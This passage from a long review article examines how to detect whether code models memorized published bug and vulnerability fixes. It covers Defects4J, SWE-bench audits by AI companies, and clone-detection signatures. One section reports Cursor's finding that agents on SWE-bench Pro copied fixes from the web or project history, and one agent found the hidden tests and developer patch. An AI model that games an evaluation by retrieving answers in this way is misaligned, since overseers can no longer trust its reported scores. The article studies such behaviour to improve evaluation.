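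In the least predictable code, the drops grew again for three of the models. De Koning and colleagues attribute this to brittleness, where small changes easily disrupt a model's output because its predictions are already uncertain. In predictable files, easier bugs could also explain large drops, because a model with a higher initial success rate has more room to decline. Predictability is measured on the original file, which contains the bug, so it can't show whether the model has memorized the fix.

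### Changing the code so that the old fix no longer fits

In 2025, researchers proposed using a statistical hypothesis test to detect memorization. The null hypothesis is that the model has not memorized the fix. The investigator chooses an event that would be very unlikely if this were true, and rejects the hypothesis if the event occurs.

They tested for two such events on Defects4J. The first was an exact match with the developers' fix. Exact matches made up 79% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87% of CodeLlama-7B's. But an exact match is unlikely only if the bug has several plausible fixes.

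The second test changed the faulty code so much that the original fix should no longer have been the answer. GPT-3.5 still produced exactly the original fix for 82% of the bugs tested, and CodeLlama-7B did so for 88%. This is better evidence of memorization, because a model working from the changed code should have produced a different fix.

An investigator could do the same with the invented function by making it also write a zero byte after the message. The buffer then needs one more byte, and the correct check becomes `if (len >= cap) return -1;`. A model that still writes `len > cap` may be repeating the published fix, or it may have made an ordinary off-by-one mistake, so the test would work better on a flaw with an unusual fix.

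### Low sensitivity on Defects4J and CVEfixes

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about Defects4J. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks, making larger and larger changes to each task. For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. If *m_k* is the average quality of a model's answers at step *k*, then

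sensitivity = the largest value of *m_k* − *m_(k+1)* over all steps

(The paper defines *m* with an edit distance, which would rise as answers got worse, so the scores presumably use a measure that is higher for better answers.)

The idea is that performance drops abruptly when a model relies on memory and gradually when it relies on understanding. Sensitivity is 0.2 if quality falls from 1.0 to 0 in five equal steps, but 0.5 if quality falls from 1.0 to 0.5 in one step and then stays there, even though the total loss is smaller.

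Sensitivity on Defects4J was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other program repair benchmarks. On CVEfixes, a collection of security fixes, it was below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models generalize from this data rather than merely memorizing it.

The models had to detect vulnerabilities in CVEfixes, not fix them, so the result isn't direct evidence about repair. In a detection task, a model that gives the same answer to every question has a sensitivity of zero, whatever it has learned or memorized.

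The results for the other repair benchmarks also suggest that sensitivity is a poor guide to memorization. QuixBugs, all of which Zhou and colleagues found in StarCoder's training data, had high sensitivity. But ConDefects, which its creators built to avoid leaked bugs, had the highest, at about 0.7 for most models. Some of the tested models are newer than ConDefects and may have trained on it, but the benchmark may also be harder. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from memorization.

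The findings of Djiré and colleagues conflict less with those of De Koning and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Both teams found that models do worse on altered versions of Defects4J. Djiré and colleagues call the drop small because it is larger on other repair benchmarks, while De Koning and colleagues call it substantial because they found no consistent drop on GitBug-Java.

The kind of change also matters. Djiré and colleagues only renamed variables. In the other experiment, renaming alone significantly hurt only Gemma, while nesting an `else if` hurt both Claude and GPT-4o. A test that relies only on renaming could therefore miss a model's dependence on familiar code structure.

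The conflict with the 2025 hypothesis tests is deeper, because the same behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions. A model that returns the developers' fix however much the code changes would have low sensitivity, which Djiré and colleagues would usually count as generalization. Under the hypothesis test, this would count as memorization if the changes should have ruled out that fix. Djiré and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain their own results for Defects4J and CVEfixes. A model trained on many copies of the same code may learn to tolerate small changes to that code without learning anything more general.

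### Pointing to the wrong line

A repair prompt can also make a memorized fix easier to reproduce. In *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, Camporese and Massacci list three hidden aids, or "invisible hands", in tests of vulnerability repair: leaked code, the exact location of the flaw, and a prompt that removes the vulnerable lines and asks the model to fill the gap. Such a prompt turns repair into the kind of text completion that models are trained to do.

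One planned experiment on Java vulnerabilities would deliberately mark the wrong line, 2, 4 or 8 lines above or below the right one. The reasoning was that a model relying on memory would be unaffected by the mark, so a large error should do no more harm than a small one. Failing to find a difference between the success rates for large and small errors wouldn't show that they are nearly equal, so the plan uses an equivalence test, which drug regulators use to compare a generic drug with the original.

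The plan also includes altered vulnerabilities, some with non-English variable names, so that no published fix matches them exactly. A second model would review each patch before testing. This would show whether the model recognizes correct patches more easily when they resemble published ones.

Camporese and Massacci's main example is a nine-line Java function that treats every object in a list as a number without checking its type. They told GPT-3.5 that the flaw was on a line containing only a curly bracket, four lines above the real one. It returned the developers' fix anyway, and they ask how likely this would be without memorization. The result seems quite likely even then, because the model had the whole function and the unchecked conversion is the most suspicious thing in it. When they marked the `return` line instead, GPT-3.5 invented a different flaw and fixed that.

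The same objection applies to the whole design, because a good programmer would also ignore a mark on a curly bracket. Equal success rates could therefore result from either memory or competence. The sample may also be too small, since the benchmarks contain only 50 to 100 suitable vulnerabilities. With 50 independent attempts in each of two groups and a success rate of 25%, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 percentage points either way, so the test could not establish that the rates are any closer than that.

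A search found no published results from this plan. The closest evidence is in *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. Its three best models repaired an average of 46.3 vulnerabilities with no line marked, 54.3 with the correct line marked and 42.7 with a wrong line marked. The models therefore used the location, which a model working purely from memory would not need. But they made only about 8% fewer repairs with a wrong line marked than with no line marked, and the totals can't show whether the remaining repairs came from memory or ordinary competence.

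### Taking away the repository

Agents usually search a project's code before repairing a bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) withheld the repository to find out what models had already learned about SWE-bench Verified. They ran three tests.

In the file test, a model saw only the bug report and the project's name, and had to name a file the developers had changed. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 76% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers excluded reports that mention file paths or import statements, it still succeeded on 70%, compared with 50% on mostly newer bugs from the same projects and 47% on bugs from other popular projects. The comparison within the same projects is more informative, because a model can know how a project arranges its files without having seen a particular fix. However, people checked the SWE-bench Verified bugs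 by hand, so their reports may be clearer than most.

For the function test, the researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the model to write them from the rest of the file and the bug report. The score was the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the developers' version. Claude Opus 4 scored 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer bugs from the same projects and 13.9% on bugs from other projects. The higher score on SWE-bench Verified suggests that the model remembered some of the code, but the score covers whole functions, so the fix itself may have little effect on the score.

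The completion test comes closest to measuring partial memorization. The model saw only the code before an edited passage and had to continue it, without the bug report. The researchers counted a bug if at least one hunk matched the developers' version exactly. The rates ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since a hunk may be a single line and a patch with many hunks has many chances to match. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so nobody knows how often the same models would match hunks they had never seen. (The next section covers OpenAI's attempts to elicit patches.)

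In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) repeated the file test with two Claude models and other collections of Python bugs. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5. For the results in the last column, the model also received a list of the project's files.

| Collection | Named every edited file | Named at least one | Named at least one, with the file list |
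|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the first column, where the model did about five times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox. Much of that gap probably reflects the number of files in each fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the model named every file almost as often as it named at least one, which would happen if most fixes changed a single file. On BeetleBox, it named every file much less often than it named at least one, so many of the fixes there probably change several files. The second column is a fairer comparison, and there the model did only 1.7 times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox. With the file list, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January 2025 bugs than on SWE-bench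 Verified.

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, by Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, compared security flaws in open-source code with flaws in private code that the models could not have trained on. The researchers gave five models the files that a security fix had changed and asked which methods were vulnerable. On average, developers had changed 56% of the methods the models named for 100 flaws in open-source Java projects, and 34% for 35 flaws in one company's private code. Memorization could explain the gap, but so could differences between the projects. When the researchers split the open-source flaws by date, they found no clear effect. The test also measured detection, so a model could have remembered that a method was vulnerable without remembering the fix.

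### Comparing the altered answers with the fix

De Koning and colleagues checked whether patches passed the tests, not whether they resembled the developers' fixes. Measuring that resemblance with a clone score would help explain why success fell. The auditor would need to compare each patch with both the original developer patch and a copy altered in the same way as the code.

Suppose the auditor renames `cap` to `limit` throughout the invented function. The table gives the token overlap between three possible answers and each reference, counting only the added tokens.

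| Answer | Original patch | Renamed patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (len > limit) return -1;` | 0.90 | 1.00 | Works |
| `if (len > cap) return -1;` | 1.00 | 0.90 | Doesn't compile |
| `if (len > limit) len = limit;` | 0.60 | 0.70 | Stops the overflow, behaves differently |

A test of success rates would count the answer that still uses `cap` as a failure, and so as part of the drop. Yet it is the only one of the three answers that contains a name that does not appear in the prompt. Since `cap` is a common abbreviation, a more distinctive name would be better evidence that the model remembered the original code.

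A working answer that uses `limit` is harder to interpret. A model that partly remembers the fix could easily adapt it to the new name, and a model that had never seen the fix could write the same line, so renaming can't distinguish between the two.

Clone scores can also show whether the repairs a model loses when the code is rewritten were close matches to the developers' patches. Suppose a model repairs 80 of 100 original bugs, and 40 of its patches are close matches. After the code is rewritten, it repairs only 60. If brittleness is the cause, about ten of the 20 lost repairs should be close matches. If 18 are, memorization is the better explanation. Close matches are more common on bugs with one obvious fix, and a model that understands such a bug should have little trouble repairing it again after a few names and loops have changed.

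## Audits by AI companies of their bug-fixing scores

AI companies can search their own training data and read the full logs of their test runs, which outside researchers usually can't do. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor each published an audit of scores on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model must fix bugs or add features in open-source projects. Most of the tasks involve ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities, but their fixes are public in the same way, and some are as short as the check in the invented function.

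### OpenAI's search for remembered fixes

OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of them, from the web framework Django. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI traces this information to Django's release notes. A search of the training data for copies of the patch would not have found the release notes, because they are prose.

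The company then questioned three models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, developer patch and tests.
2. It questioned the model for up to 15 turns and adapted its prompts to the answers. It could also write the opening words of the model's reply.
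3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For each "strong" case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. People reviewed the "strong" examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced the developer patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, and it reports no results for bugs the models could not have seen. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how often a persistent questioner who has the answer would get a "strong" rating just by giving hints. Liang and colleagues, who tested models without the repository, did include newer bugs for comparison.

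The best of the three published examples comes from Gemini. The prompt gave only a task ID, `django__django-11099`, and asked for the task text and the patch. The bug is in the pattern Django uses to check usernames. In Python, `$` at the end of a pattern also matches just before a final line break, so a username could end in one. The developers replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Gemini wrote both changes with the right file name and line numbers. It could not have worked them out from the prompt, which didn't describe the bug.

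DiffBLEU would measure this match poorly, because it ignores literal values and the whole fix lies inside two literal strings. Any patch that changed those two strings, even to something useless, would get a full score for its changed tokens.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence that the model memorized the fix. The model was told in the prompt that a fix in the astronomy library Astropy had stopped a certain automatic conversion, and was asked for the code involved. It named the file and the function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. But those lines were in Astropy's source code until the developers' patch deleted them, so a model trained only on the old file could have quoted them too.

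### A Django patch with the right lines in the wrong place

For its own model, OpenAI published the answer to a question about Django task 11451. The prompt included the task ID and part of the description, which said that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". GPT-5.2 completed the sentence correctly, named the file and method, and wrote a patch that it labelled as approximate. OpenAI calls the result the exact developer patch. The two added lines are indeed identical, but GPT-5.2 put them earlier in the method:

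```python
# Developer patch
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)   # try the site's own login field
if username is None or password is None:              # added
    return                                            # added
# (then look up the user in the database)

# GPT-5.2's patch
if username is None or password is None:              # added
    return                                            # added
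UserModel = get_user_model()                          # not in the real method
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)   # now too late
# (then look up the user in the database)
```

The difference affects users of sites that identify people by another field, such as an email address, and call this method with an `email` value and no `username`. The developers' version takes the name from that field before checking whether anything is missing. GPT-5.2's version stops before reading that field, so nobody could log in that way.

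The added lines alone are a Type-1 clone. The patched methods are a Type-3 clone, since one has a block in a different place and an extra statement, and the methods aren't functionally equivalent. The guard has ten tokens, like the invented check. The table below shows how the detectors would treat it if the rest of the method is as GPT-5.2 wrote it.

| Detector | Match? | Effect of the different position |
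|---|---|---|
| Simian | Only on the seven unchanged lines after the guard | None |
| NiCad | Whole method, at the 30% limit | Three of 13 lines don't match |
| SourcererCC | Yes, 1.0 on the added tokens | None, because it ignores order |
| MOSS | If *k* is 25 characters or fewer | A longer *k* prevents the match |
| DiffBLEU, adapted to Python | Very probably | Lowers only the context scores |
| Dependence graph | In part | The guard reads `username` from a different source |
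| Execution | On ordinary logins | Visible if a test logs in by email |

NiCad would rate the unpatched method closer to the developers' version (17% of lines unmatched) than GPT-5.2's method (23%). DiffBLEU would give GPT-5.2's patch the full 0.60 for the changed tokens, so its context scores would need to average only 0.38 to pass the 0.75 threshold.

This is a good example of partial memorization because the model seems to have memorized the text of the fix but not its position. The prompt contained half of the condition but no mention of the password or the method. An auditor who compared only the added lines would report a perfect copy, while one who only ran the tests might report a failed repair.

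### Faulty tests and the withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI also checked the quality of the tests. It selected 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail that isn't in the description. One task from the code checker pylint requires a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests cover features outside the description. For one bug in the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' patch resolved three issues, but the description covers only one.

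Such tests can reveal memorization by accident, since a model that has seen the fix knows the required name. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them in an average run. The model may have memorized the fixes, it may be good at guessing how a project names things, or the tests may be less demanding than the reviewers thought.

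In February, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete patch word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

OpenAI's reasons concerned the quality of the tasks, not contamination. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests enforce details that the prompt omits, some prompts are misleading or leave out requirements, and some tests are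 so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two. OpenAI did not name a replacement benchmark.

Weak tests can also hide partial memorization. A model that has memorized one of a fix's three hunks could pass a test that checks only that hunk, and it would score the same as a model that had solved the whole problem.

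### Anthropic's screen for memorized patches

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic examined the patches that models wrote during the benchmark instead of asking them to recite fixes. A version of Claude compared each patch with the developer patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorized the fix.

The auditor looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or a distinctive comment that matched the original. It was instructed to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce given the constraints of the problem. Unlike a clone detector, it therefore had to estimate where the similarity came from. A separate rule-based check looked for long stretches of identical comments.

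Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by every model in the comparison. If any attempt was suspicious, it removed that problem for all the models and recalculated their scores. It repeated this for thresholds from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.7, which Anthropic calls deliberately sensitive, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table subtracts those 3.5 points from the original lead.

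| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold, apart from some noise at the strictest ones, where fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

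The company reports signs of memorization in all three benchmarks, even though it had tried to remove their contents from the training data. In one run, the model worked out a solution, built it and tested it before it seemed to recall the developers' version. Its final patch contained their exact helper functions. A similarity score would flag that patch, which probably was memorized in part, but the model had already solved the problem without the developers' version.

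Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder problems. As the screen became less strict and suspicious problems returned, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The effect could be large. If the lead on SWE-bench Verified shrank by the full 3.5 points, Mythos Preview's lead on the removed problems must have been between 33 and 53 points, compared with 9.6 on the rest. Some of that gap is expected, because a patch that matches the developers' nearly always passes. Based on the overall scores, Opus 4.6 can solve at most 86% of the problems that Mythos Preview can solve. If Mythos Preview solved every removed problem and Opus 4.6 solved 86% of them, the lead would be 14 points.

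Anthropic's removal rule also drops problems that the older models may have memorized. Anthropic describes the rule as conservative for this reason, but dropping those problems favours Mythos Preview. If one model solves 94 of 100 problems and another solves 81, removing ten that both solved raises the lead from 13 percentage points to 14.4.

The instruction to discount obvious overlap also makes the screen less useful for security fixes. A competent programmer might well write `if (len > cap) return -1;`, so the auditor should give that line a low probability of memorization even when the model memorized it. The screen is better suited to long patches with unusual details.

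### An objection to the threshold sweep

Anthropic admits that its detectors are imperfect but argues that the result holds at every threshold. However, changing the threshold doesn't correct errors in the probabilities the auditor assigns. If the auditor gives memorized patches a low probability of being memorized, almost no threshold will exclude them.

The GitHub user kmdupr33 published a simulation of the problem in *anthropic-error*. An older model solves about 80% of 500 problems, and a newer model solves those and half of the rest. The simulation assumes that the newer model memorized all the extra solutions and gives them higher memorization scores. The newer model still stays 9 to 10 points ahead, on average, at every threshold.

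However, the simulation filters each model by that model's own scores, whereas Anthropic scores all models on the same remaining problems. In the simulation, a memorized problem is dropped from the newer model's results but still counts as a failure for the older one. Under Anthropic's rule, the simulated lead would fall from 10 points to about 4.5 at a threshold of 0.7 and to 2.7 at 0.5, so Anthropic's screen would have given a clear warning in this case.

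The objection still works if the detector is worse than the simulated one. Suppose an older model solves 80 of 100 problems, and a newer one solves the same 80 plus 14 more, all from memory. At a given threshold, the detector wrongly flags five problems that both models solved, along with some of the 14:

| Remembered fixes flagged | Problems left | Newer model | Older model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
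| 0 of 14 | 95 | 93.7% | 78.9% | 14.7 |
| 3 of 14 | 92 | 93.5% | 81.5% | 12.0 |
| 7 of 14 | 88 | 93.2% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 14 of 14 | 81 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 0 |

A detector that caught about a third of the remembered fixes would narrow the lead by 3.5 points, the largest narrowing Anthropic observed, even though memory explains the entire gain. If the detector gave remembered fixes the same range of scores as the others, every threshold would remove the same share of both, so the lead would stay at 14 points.

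Anthropic doesn't report how many memorized patches its auditor catches, and measuring this would require patches of known origin. The language models that Meeus and colleagues used as judges missed many true matches, so it is quite possible for a detector to miss most memorized fixes.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that memory explains the whole gain. Anthropic says Mythos Preview also improved on internal coding benchmarks that are absent from all training data, although it gives no scores for them alongside the screen. On SWE-bench Pro, the model's 24.4-point lead amounts to about 178 additional problems. For memory alone to explain that lead, Mythos Preview would have had to remember the fixes for nearly all of them, on a benchmark where OpenAI had found few leaks in other models. Anthropic's conclusion is probably right for most of the improvement, but the internal benchmarks support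 it better than the threshold sweep does.

### Later system cards

Anthropic has released several models since then, and its published method has changed little. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, reports that Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Both that card and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, refer readers to the April document for the memorization screen. The April screen covered patches by other models, so it can't show how many of the newer models' patches are memorized.

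In April, Anthropic wrote that SWE-bench Pro had "no public ground-truth leakage", meaning that the answers weren't publicly available. Both June documents instead describe the leakage as "reduced".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists SWE-bench Verified among its evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists only the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions of SWE-bench. Those two models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, four months after OpenAI published the patches from its audit, so their training data could include the audit.

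### Fixes that agents looked up

Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer, investigated retrieval of known answers rather than memorization. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports on 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read the task and complete log of each run without knowing whether the run had succeeded. It judged that the agent had retrieved the known answer in 63% of the successful runs.

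In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted change or the repaired file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's history for the later commit that fixed the bug. One agent found a web page with both the hidden tests and the developer patch. In a SWE-bench Multilingual run, another agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq and failed because the test machine had a newer version installed. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and looked for the fix.

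Jain then repeated the tests with the project history removed and internet access limited to package downloads:

| Benchmark | Model | Normal access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

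On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 solved about 55% of all tasks in runs where it retrieved the fix, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions had no other effect, the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. A model that retrieves or remembers a fix may not have needed it.

Retrieval can also distort comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with normal access but by only 6 with restricted access.

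Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with other AI companies and promotes its own benchmark, built from private code. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor had little reason to exaggerate that drop. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so some of the drop may be unrelated to retrieved fixes. The exact rates also depend on the prompt, since agents tried to find the answer more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. The SWE-bench team has since removed later commits from its test environments, but Cursor used copies from before that change.

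A fix that an agent copied from the web will also have a high similarity score, because it will closely match the developer patch, including the comments and helper functions that Anthropic's auditor treats as signs of memory. An auditor should therefore check the logs for retrieval first, then use clone detection on the runs where they find none.

Shen and colleagues' results for Opus 4.8 on SEC-bench especially need this check. If the agent had web access and used it to find fixes even half as often as in Cursor's runs, retrieval alone could explain all of its close matches with the developers' patches.

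## What contamination audits could borrow from clone detection

When a vulnerability becomes public, security engineers search other programs for copies of the vulnerable code. Many of the copies already contain the fix, so the search tools have to distinguish functions that differ by only a few tokens. Several tools do this by comparing each function with both the flaw and its patch. An auditor looking for memorized fixes could reuse that comparison, along with the methods clone researchers use to test detectors. The auditor would also need to control for where the matching code came from, which clone detectors don't do.

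### Signatures built from a flaw and its fix

VUDDY is a fast search tool for C and C++. It simplifies every function, hashes the result and looks for the same hash in a dictionary of known vulnerable functions (*On the Effectiveness of Clone Detection for Detecting IoT-related Vulnerable Clones*, 2021). It finds only functions that are identical to the original or differ only in names (Feng, Wu and colleagues, *FIRE*, 2024). It would not report the patched version of the invented function, because the added check changes the hash. But some patches change only names, such as a fix to the image library Jasper that replaces the variable `hstartcol` with `hstartrow` (Woo, Hong and colleagues, *Movery*, 2022). VUDDY turns all variable names into one symbol, which makes the vulnerable and patched versions identical.

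A more tolerant detector also has trouble distinguishing vulnerable functions from versions with ordinary patches. *MVP* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues) ran SourcererCC on 34,019 pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. In 91.3% of the pairs, the similarity exceeded SourcererCC's 70% threshold, so a search for the vulnerable functions would also report most of the patched ones.

Their own tool, MVP, builds two signatures from each patch:

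1. Replace parameters, local variables and strings with symbols, and hash each statement.
2. Find the statements that the patch added or deleted, and trace which other statements affect them or use the same data.
3. Put the related statements from the vulnerable function into a vulnerability signature *V*, and the related statements that exist only in the patched function into a patch signature *P*.
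4. Report a function *f* as vulnerable if it contains every deleted statement and

|*V* ∩ *f*| / |*V*| > 0.8 and |*P* ∩ *f*| / |*P*| ≤ 0.2

MVP applies the same limits to the data and control links between statements.

For the invented function, *V* contains the three statements that use `len`, and *P* contains `if(PARAM>PARAM)` and `return-1;`. The patched and unpatched functions both contain all of *V*. Adding the check raises the share of *P* in the function from 0 to 1, but changes SourcererCC's score by only 0.14.

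An auditor would look for a high share of *P*, where MVP looks for a low one:

| Answer | Statements of *P* that it contains |
|---|---|
| New comment | 2 of 2 |
| Renamed variables | 2 of 2 |
| Braces and a log call | 2 of 2 |
| Reversed comparison, `if (cap > len) return -1;` | 2 of 2 |
| Opposite condition | 1 of 2 |
| Truncation | 1 of 2 |
| Unpatched function | 0 of 2 |

The denominator counts only the developers' statements, so the extra log call doesn't lower the score. The score also measures partial memorization directly. A patch that contains one of the developers' two equal-sized hunks would score 0.5, whereas DiffBLEU would not flag it.

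The reversed comparison accepts oversized messages, but it gets a full score because replacing names with placeholders turns both `len > cap` and `cap > len` into `PARAM>PARAM`. MOVERY, the tool by Woo and colleagues, stores each line with and without its names, and uses the names if the vulnerable and patched functions would otherwise look the same. An auditor could compare both forms for every fix.

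Reworded fixes are harder to detect. MVP wrongly reported one function as vulnerable because the function cleared a structure with `memset`, while the known patch used the equivalent `bzero`. *VMud* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) matches equivalent statements and handles fixes that span several functions. *VulCoCo* (2025) adds a language model that checks whether a candidate still has the flaw.

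FIRE, the tool by Feng and colleagues, keeps a function only if it is at least as close to the vulnerable version as to the patched one. Reversing this test would not help an auditor much, because all five of the original invented answers, including the one that truncates, are closer to the patched version by token overlap.

These studies use signatures to find vulnerable code, so using them to compare AI patches with published ones is only a proposal.

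### Choosing reference patches and reporting matches

An audit may need more than one reference patch per vulnerability. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) found that 1,646 of 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches had more than one patch, and that these had 2.55 on average. In 830 cases, developers had patched different branches or projects separately, and in 641, the first patch was incomplete.

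Woo and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language Lua that also affected the database Redis, which contains an old copy of Lua. Lua's developers fixed it by rearranging several lines of a function, while the Redis team changed one line to reserve more memory, as Lua's bug tracker had suggested. An auditor who used only the patch from Lua's repository could fail to detect that a model had memorized the Redis fix.

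Collecting every published version has drawbacks. In 127 of the records that Qi and colleagues examined, the linked commits include one that introduced the vulnerability, and the auditor would have to remove that commit. Extra references also make a coincidental match more likely, so tasks with public fixes and control tasks should have similar numbers of references.

The auditor should report matches by clone type and by the share of hunks matched, because a 25% match rate could come from exact copies of long fixes or from loosely similar length checks. In a Linux kernel example from Qi and colleagues, three commits each add a `memset` call to a different function. A model that wrote only one of these calls would have a Type-1 match for one hunk of three.

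Li, Liu and colleagues have tried something similar with training-data detectors, scoring them separately under each clone definition. Renamed copies counted as training data under Type-2 but not under Type-1. On one model, the score of the best detector, ReCaLL, fell from 0.782 to 0.741 under the wider definitions. They tested whole functions rather than individual fixes, so reporting fixes this way is still a proposal.

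### Measuring the detector's errors

An auditor needs to know how many copies the detector misses. The developers of the search tools measured recall against a list of the correct reports pooled from the tools they compared. These are the recall figures from three such comparisons, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Tool | Xiao and colleagues | Woo and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
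| VUDDY | 22% | 17% | 46% |
| ReDeBug | 45% | 38% | – |
| MVP | 87% | 54% | – |
| MOVERY | – | 96% | 30% |
| FIRE | – | – | 77% |

MOVERY found 96% of the known copies in its developers' own test and about 30% in the later one. The tests used different programs and vulnerabilities, and also different lists of known copies. Each list leaves out any copy that every tool in that comparison missed. An auditor who pooled matches from a few detectors would likewise leave out any copy that all of them missed.

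Planting edited copies of developer patches, as in the mutation method, avoids this problem and lets the auditor measure recall separately for each kind of edit. *VulCoCo* includes a synthetic benchmark of this kind for vulnerable code, and Li, Liu and colleagues planted edited functions. Doing the same with fixes remains a proposal. It would show which kinds of edit a detector misses, but not its overall recall, because nobody knows how often models make each kind of edit when they reproduce a fix.

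To estimate precision, people can judge a random sample of matches. Two security analysts checked MOVERY's reports this way. If judges accept 90 of 100 sampled matches, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 83% to 94%. The judges should not know which fixes were public before the model's cutoff, since knowing this could influence their decisions.

The auditor should also set the threshold before looking at the results. Shen and colleagues did this for DiffBLEU by setting it on one sample and checking it on another. Xiao and colleagues chose MVP's thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 through a sensitivity analysis within MVP's own evaluation, which may have made its results look better. For an audit, the separate sample should include fixes known to have been written independently, so that the threshold reflects how often independent fixes match as well as how similar they look to people.

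### Giving rare details more weight

An auditor could use the Bayes calculation for matching patches to weight each detail that matches. If *r* is the chance of a match when the model remembers the fix, and *q* the chance when it does not, then

weight = log₂(*r* / *q*)

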